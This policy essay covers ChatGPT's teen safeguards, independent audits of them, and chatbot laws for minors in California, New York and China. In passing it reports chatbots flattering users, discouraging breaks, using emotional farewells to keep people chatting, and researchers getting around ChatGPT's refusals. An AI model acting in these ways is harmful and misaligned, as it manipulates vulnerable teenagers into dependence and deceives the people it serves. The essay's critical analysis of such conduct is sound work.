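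The auditors infer that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection when they first disclose a crisis. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that alerts are rare for everyone. The 251 crisis prompts produced two alerts, fewer than one per hundred, so a short conversation would usually produce none even if history made no difference. ChatGPT may also avoid repeating an alert on the same topic. Either way, a parent could not rely on the alerts.

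When the auditors tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. They accept that ChatGPT, with over a billion weekly users, may need a different system. People use a specialised app for help with their mental health, whereas ChatGPT has to distinguish a crisis from a novel, a school project or a joke. Still, an hour of explicit conversation provides far more evidence for that judgement than a single ambiguous sentence.

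Faster alerts can also do harm. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him might have put her in more danger. Reviewers might reasonably withhold an alert in such a case, though there is no evidence that they did so here. Frequent false alarms could lead teenagers to unlink their accounts or stop confiding in anyone.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

OpenAI relies on age prediction to find teenagers who have registered as adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the system considers how long an account has existed, when its user is active, how they use it and what age they have stated. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. If OpenAI moves an adult to the teenage version by mistake, they can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside verification service.

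The testers tried to trigger this system on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning middle-school homework, puberty, summer camps and lifts from parents. Some prompts stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this, and one gave the correct age, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

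OpenAI told Fried that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting a stated age. Users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test showed that a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult can spend at least a week without the full safeguards. It lasted only one week, so it does not show whether the accounts would have switched to ChatGPT for Teens later.

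In December 2025, OpenAI said that it would default to the under-18 version when it was not confident of someone's age. An account whose user repeatedly claims to be 13 surely raises that doubt. There is some reason for caution, since a parent or teacher might also ask about middle-school homework, and an adult might type "I'm 13" as a joke. But applying the teenage safeguards at once would inconvenience a few adults, who could reverse the change with a selfie.

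OpenAI also has a small financial reason to be cautious about classifying accounts as under 18, because it does not show adverts on those accounts. Nothing in the audit suggests that this influenced the design, and the company would also lose users if it sent too many adults to an identity check. OpenAI has not published how many minors its system misses or how many adults it wrongly flags, and outsiders need both figures to judge how it balances the two errors.

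OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the account settings show whether ChatGPT treats a user as under 18, so parents can check this themselves. The settings are more reliable than the chatbot's replies, because ChatGPT can mention a user's age correctly even when the account is still an adult one.

### Earlier audits and the call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a high risk in October 2025, after the launch of parental controls. It found that ChatGPT worked best for learning and creativity and became less safe in long conversations. The following month, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the use of chatbots for this kind of support an unacceptable risk. The audit, conducted with a Stanford psychiatry lab, covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than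 before but consistently failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people.

The companies' objections were similar in both years. Education Week (2025) reports that Meta said the auditors had tested its chatbot before important updates, while another company said the auditors had overlooked its hotlines, break reminders and parental notifications. Such objections have some merit because chatbots change faster than auditors can test them. Companies could reduce the problem by giving auditors access before a launch, as Common Sense Media recommends.

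The ratings do not show whether ChatGPT became safer or more dangerous over the year, because the auditors have added tests and the product has changed. In a 2025 test covered by CBS News, other researchers easily got around ChatGPT's refusals on harmful subjects, but in the 2026 audit it generally withheld information on those subjects. This may be progress, or it may be because the two groups used different prompts.

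The auditors want OpenAI to bar teenagers from ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work, and to treat all users as under age unless it has verified that they are adults. This would protect teenagers who might otherwise trust ChatGPT in a crisis. But teenagers who use Study mode well would lose it, and hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age. Some teenagers would move to other chatbots, and the 2025 audit gives little reason to think those would be safer for mental-health support.

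Several of the auditors' other recommendations would be much easier to carry out. OpenAI could name a hotline in every reply to a suicidal teenager, remove the answer option from Study mode, include the time of the conversation in each alert, and stop asking for feedback during a crisis.

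## Laws on chatbots and minors: California, New York and China

Until 2025, companies largely chose their own safeguards for teenagers. California, New York and China now have binding rules for companion chatbots, and the newest American laws also appear to cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. These rules mainly address emotional reliance and do little to stop users from trusting wrong answers or losing practice at skills. No study has yet measured whether any of the rules reduces reliance.

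### California's first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, video-game bots that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

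This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of its intended purpose. ChatGPT can remember a user and comfort them after a quarrel, and people do not use it "only" for productivity, so SB 243 probably covers it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also thinks the law could affect chatbots that are not purely social.

Companies must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

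- tell them they are talking to AI;
- remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

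The duties towards minors are easy to meet. The law does not require a break reminder for a teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening, and a company that makes no effort to learn users' ages will know of few minors to whom the duties apply. CalMatters (2025) reports that a technology trade group dropped its opposition after changes to the bill, while child-safety groups that had supported it turned against it. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids*).

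### The veto and the ballot proposal

Common Sense Media preferred another bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with a child.

Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (Newsday, 2025). The trade group TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, raised similar concerns, saying the bill threatened students' access to learning tools and crisis support, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

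The objection has some merit because language models give varied replies and determined users can often get round their restrictions. A company can make harmful replies very rare, but it can hardly promise that its chatbot is incapable of giving one. If one reply in a million is harmful and teenagers receive ten million replies a day, they will receive about ten harmful replies a day. A strict reading of "foreseeably capable" could make that chatbot illegal for children, even if it were much safer than its rivals.

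In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly backed a ballot measure that would have let Californians vote directly on a broad set of chatbot rules for children. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), other child-safety and civil-society groups criticised both the measure and the process, and preferred ordinary legislation. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and legislators built on their proposal in two bills.

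The proposal came only three months after the veto, so OpenAI may have supported it because it expected regulation and wanted to help write it, not because it wanted strict rules. Still, the law that followed covered several of the same subjects, including age checks, audits and limits on content.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed that law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It defines a companion chatbot the same way SB 243 does. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) exempts chatbots that universities offer only for education or that employers offer only for work. Legislators would hardly have needed these exemptions if the law covered only services like Replika, so the exemptions strengthen the case that the law applies to general-purpose assistants.

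The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. By default, a child's account must have push notifications off and a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day. The chatbot must also not carry earlier conversations into new ones, although this rule is somewhat flexible for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these defaults, so they stay fixed for a teenager without a linked parent. In ChatGPT for Teens, by contrast, Quiet Hours are off until someone sets them.

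The daily limit works better than a timer that restarts with every chat, but it treats all use alike. A pupil who spends two hours working through algebra with Study mode uses as much of the daily allowance as one who spends two hours talking to a fictional boyfriend. A pupil who copies every answer in ten minutes uses very little of it.

Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. This wording avoids the main problem with AB 1064, because one bad reply would not by itself prove that a company's measures were unreasonable.

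Legislators changed the rule on flattery as the bill progressed. According to the committee's analysis, a June version covered validation that was likely to impair the user's autonomy and was either meant to increase engagement or had that as its main effect. Proving this might have required internal documents or experiments. The final law covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which a prosecutor can judge from the chat itself. But a chatbot can calmly take a teenager's side in every quarrel without praising them. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no detectable difference to how endorsement affected people's judgement, so the law may miss the more harmful part of sycophancy.

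Companies can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing which users are children. They must establish users' ages, mainly from data supplied by the device's operating system or app store, or give everyone the children's protections.

Enforcement is stronger too. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. Companies also need an independent child-safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue in its best month was equivalent to about $64 million a year, so a service of its size would be exempt until then despite having millions of young users.

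SB 1119 may also leave a temporary gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, without setting a date. Under California's usual rule, the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new time limits do. Unless another law covers those months, companies will have no duty to remind minors to take a break.

### New York's two laws

New York acted before California. Its first law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), dates from May 2025 and protects users of all ages. Operators of AI companions must refer suicidal users to crisis services. They must also tell all users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and every three hours during long ones.

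The law covers only systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies for this exclusion, even though some people use it for companionship.

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That clearly includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A customer-service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else.

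New York's law bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. Chatbots may not suggest that they are human or have human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, present personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. Several replies from the audit of ChatGPT for Teens would probably be illegal under this law, including "You don't have to stop talking to me" and the reply about a favourite colour.

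Some of the bans also cover harmless or useful behaviour. A chatbot may not play Napoleon for a history pupil, because it would be presenting itself as a human character. Another ban stops chatbots from using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. Read literally, it would prevent a chatbot that learned of a teenager's suicidal thoughts on Monday from taking them into account on Wednesday. California's memory rule makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, and New York's should too.

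Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's attorney general can issue regulations to clarify the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Companies unsure what counts as flattery may bar minors altogether, the outcome Newsom feared from AB 1064.

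The restrictions apply to every user in New York until the company establishes that the user is an adult. The company can accept a user's own statement about their age only if they say they are a minor. It must offer at least two ways to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information afterwards.

### China's final rules

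The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI interaction services, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, for public comment on 27 December 2025. Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

The draft applied to AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this could mean only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version, available in full in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), covers only "continuous" emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. A general-purpose assistant that explains fractions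 is therefore outside the rules, but it may be covered if it comforts the same user every night.

Under China's rules, a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction in a user must remind them prominently, for example with a pop-up, that the replies come from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also prompt users to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents both reminders as responses to dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation the two-hour reminder applies to all users.

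A pop-up is a mild response to a serious problem, because attached users who already know that their companion is artificial learn nothing from it. The rules also do not define the signs of dependence, so each company will have to decide when a user is dependent.

Other articles are more promising because they change the product for everyone. Providers may not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence, or cater to users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation to keep them. That would outlaw the emotional farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on several companion apps. Providers must also, where possible, give notice before closing a service, which should reduce the distress of a sudden loss.

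Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must offer a minors' mode with optional time limits and controls that let parents block particular characters. If any user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has come to harm, unless another law sets a different penalty. But regulators can order a company to stop offering the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules.

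### How the laws compare

| Law | Chatbots covered | What triggers the duty | What companies must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, 2025 | Those able to meet social needs, probably including general-purpose assistants | Any user, with extra duties for known minors | Crisis referrals; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Injured users, by suing |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | The same | A user who is a child or whose age the company has not established | Time limits; reasonable measures against emotional reliance and excessive flattery | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
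| New York, 2025 | Companions; general-purpose assistants may be exempt | Any user | Crisis referrals; regular notices that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general |
| New York, from January 2027 | Nearly all conversational AI | A user not shown to be an adult | Remove twelve unsafe features | Attorney general |
| China, from July 2026 | Services with continuous emotional interaction | Any user, with extra duties for minors and signs of dependence | Reminders; easy exit; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

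None of these laws requires a chatbot to withhold finished homework or warn a pupil that an answer may be wrong. Legislators have responded to suicides and sexual conversations, which are more serious than copied essays but affect far fewer teenagers.

### A federal inquiry and two school districts

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into companion chatbots and children in September 2025, but the inquiry sets no standard that companies must meet. Its main value could be the evidence it gathers. If companies had to hand over records of how they weigh engagement against safety, the FTC could learn what outsiders have mostly had to infer from lawsuits.

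Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

A ban on chatbots can protect practice in the classroom, where teachers can see what pupils are doing, but it has little effect on homework. In the NORC survey, about a quarter of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had avoided a school's block by using their own device. A ban also rules out teacher-led use, which raised mathematics scores in the Sierra Leone trial. The case for a ban is stronger for younger children, who still need to learn basic skills, than for 17-year-olds, who will soon use AI without supervision.

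### Why a common duty could change incentives

A company that limits teenagers' use may lose them to a rival that does not. The table shows how this risk could discourage two companies from adopting a limit that would benefit both. The figures are invented and give one company's yearly gain from teenage users in millions of dollars.

| | Rival has no limit | Rival has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no limit | 100 | 115 |
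| Company has a limit | 87 | 102 |

Without limits, each company earns 100. A limit costs a company 10 because teenagers chat less, but brings in 12 through fewer lawsuits and more trust from parents, so each earns 102 if both have limits. If only one has a limit, it also loses 15 to its rival. Each company earns 13 more by dropping its own limit, whatever the rival does, so neither has a reason to keep one.

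A law can change this if the expected penalty, meaning the chance of being caught times the fine, is more than $13 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $130 million. At California's rate of $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, a fine that large would require just over 26,000 affected children. China's maximum fine is far below that, so its rules depend on the threat of closure.

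OpenAI's worry that a safer model would lose users, and Meta's call for TikTok and YouTube to adopt its limits, suggest that companies think this way. Tom Pickett, chief executive of the mental-health company Headspace, hoped that SB 243 would "raise the bar on others" that lack proper protocols, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Headspace has its own chatbot, so it would benefit if less careful competitors had to spend more on safety.

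The argument fails if limits reduce earnings even when every company has them. If the gain in trust were worth only 5, both companies would earn 95 with limits and would have reason to lobby against the law. This may help explain why a trade group could accept SB 243, which barely restricts use, while a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. The coalition said it objected to burdensome and overly prescriptive compliance rules, and a group representing startups said the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies.

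A common duty must also cover the services teenagers would switch to. If it binds companion apps but not general-purpose assistants, a lonely teenager can ask ChatGPT to play the same character. Foreign apps are another gap. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks China's rules are unlikely to apply to providers abroad, and American states may struggle to collect fines from small companies overseas.

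### Age checks, bans and the patchwork of state laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes much of this approach. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are repeating the mistakes they made with social media. ITIF published the report in August 2026, before the governors signed SB 1119 and New York's second law, but many of its objections apply to both laws.

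Ambrose objects that checking everyone's age forces companies to collect more personal information and inconveniences adults. ITIF would instead have parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps receive a signal without asking for identity documents. California's system is fairly similar, since its age data also comes from the device or app store. The main difference is that ITIF's signal would be optional. It would protect privacy well but miss children whose parents never switched it on, and these may be the children with the least supervision. New York reduces the privacy risk by requiring companies to delete the data they collect, though adults must still prove their age to get an unrestricted chatbot.

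Ambrose also opposes banning chatbots for all minors, because a ban cuts them off from the benefits as well as the harms. Neither California nor New York has done this, and China bans only certain relationships with chatbots. The objection applies most strongly to New York's law, because its vague terms could lead companies to exclude minors on their own initiative.

ITIF has a good point about time limits, since heavy use is not always overreliance. Ambrose prefers to let parents set limits that suit their child. California allows this once a parent has linked an account, but a 17-year-old whose parents take no interest must keep the two-hour limit. The argument for keeping it is that such teenagers also have nobody to notice if they are in trouble. A sensible compromise would be to exempt study tools from the daily limit or let older teenagers extend it themselves.

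Ambrose also warns against the "addiction" narrative and against blaming too much on sycophancy. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues would agree about addiction, but a law can forbid a chatbot from pleading with a child to stay without classifying the child as an addict. The warning about sycophancy is less persuasive because endorsing replies swayed adults in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and there is little reason to expect teenagers to be immune.

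The last objection is that different state laws will burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. The laws do differ, and from July 2027 a company will have to manage time limits and parental settings in California while avoiding twelve loosely defined features in New York.

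A single federal law would be simpler than differing state laws, but Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Without state laws, most of the country may have no binding rules for now. A company could also apply the strictest rule on each point everywhere. It would lose more users than necessary, but its engineers would have only one version for teenagers to maintain.

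### Measuring whether the laws work

Studies are lacking partly because the laws are new. SB 243 has been in force for less than a year and China's rules for less than five months, and the two strongest American laws have not yet taken effect.

New York's restrictions begin in January 2027, and California's main duties follow in July. To estimate the effect of New York's restrictions, researchers could survey teenagers there and in states without such laws before January and again in June, then compare the changes. If the share who find it hard to stop using a chatbot fell from 12% to 9% in New York and from 12% to 11% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a reduction of two percentage points, because New York's share would probably have fallen by one point without the restrictions.

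Such a small effect would be hard to detect. By the standard formula for comparing percentages, researchers would need about 3,750 teenagers in each of the four groups (two places, each surveyed twice) to get the margin of error down to two points. Pew surveyed only 1,458 in the whole country. Companies might also introduce New York's restrictions nationwide, and then researchers could no longer use other states to see what happens without the law.

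The information companies must report will not answer the question either. SB 243 requires them to count crisis referrals, which could rise because more teenagers are in distress or because the chatbot detects distress better. California's audits will check whether companies follow the law, and the public will see only summaries. To measure reliance, legislators could require companies to give independent researchers anonymous data on how often teenagers reach a time limit, how many return as soon as it ends, and how many ask a parent to remove it.
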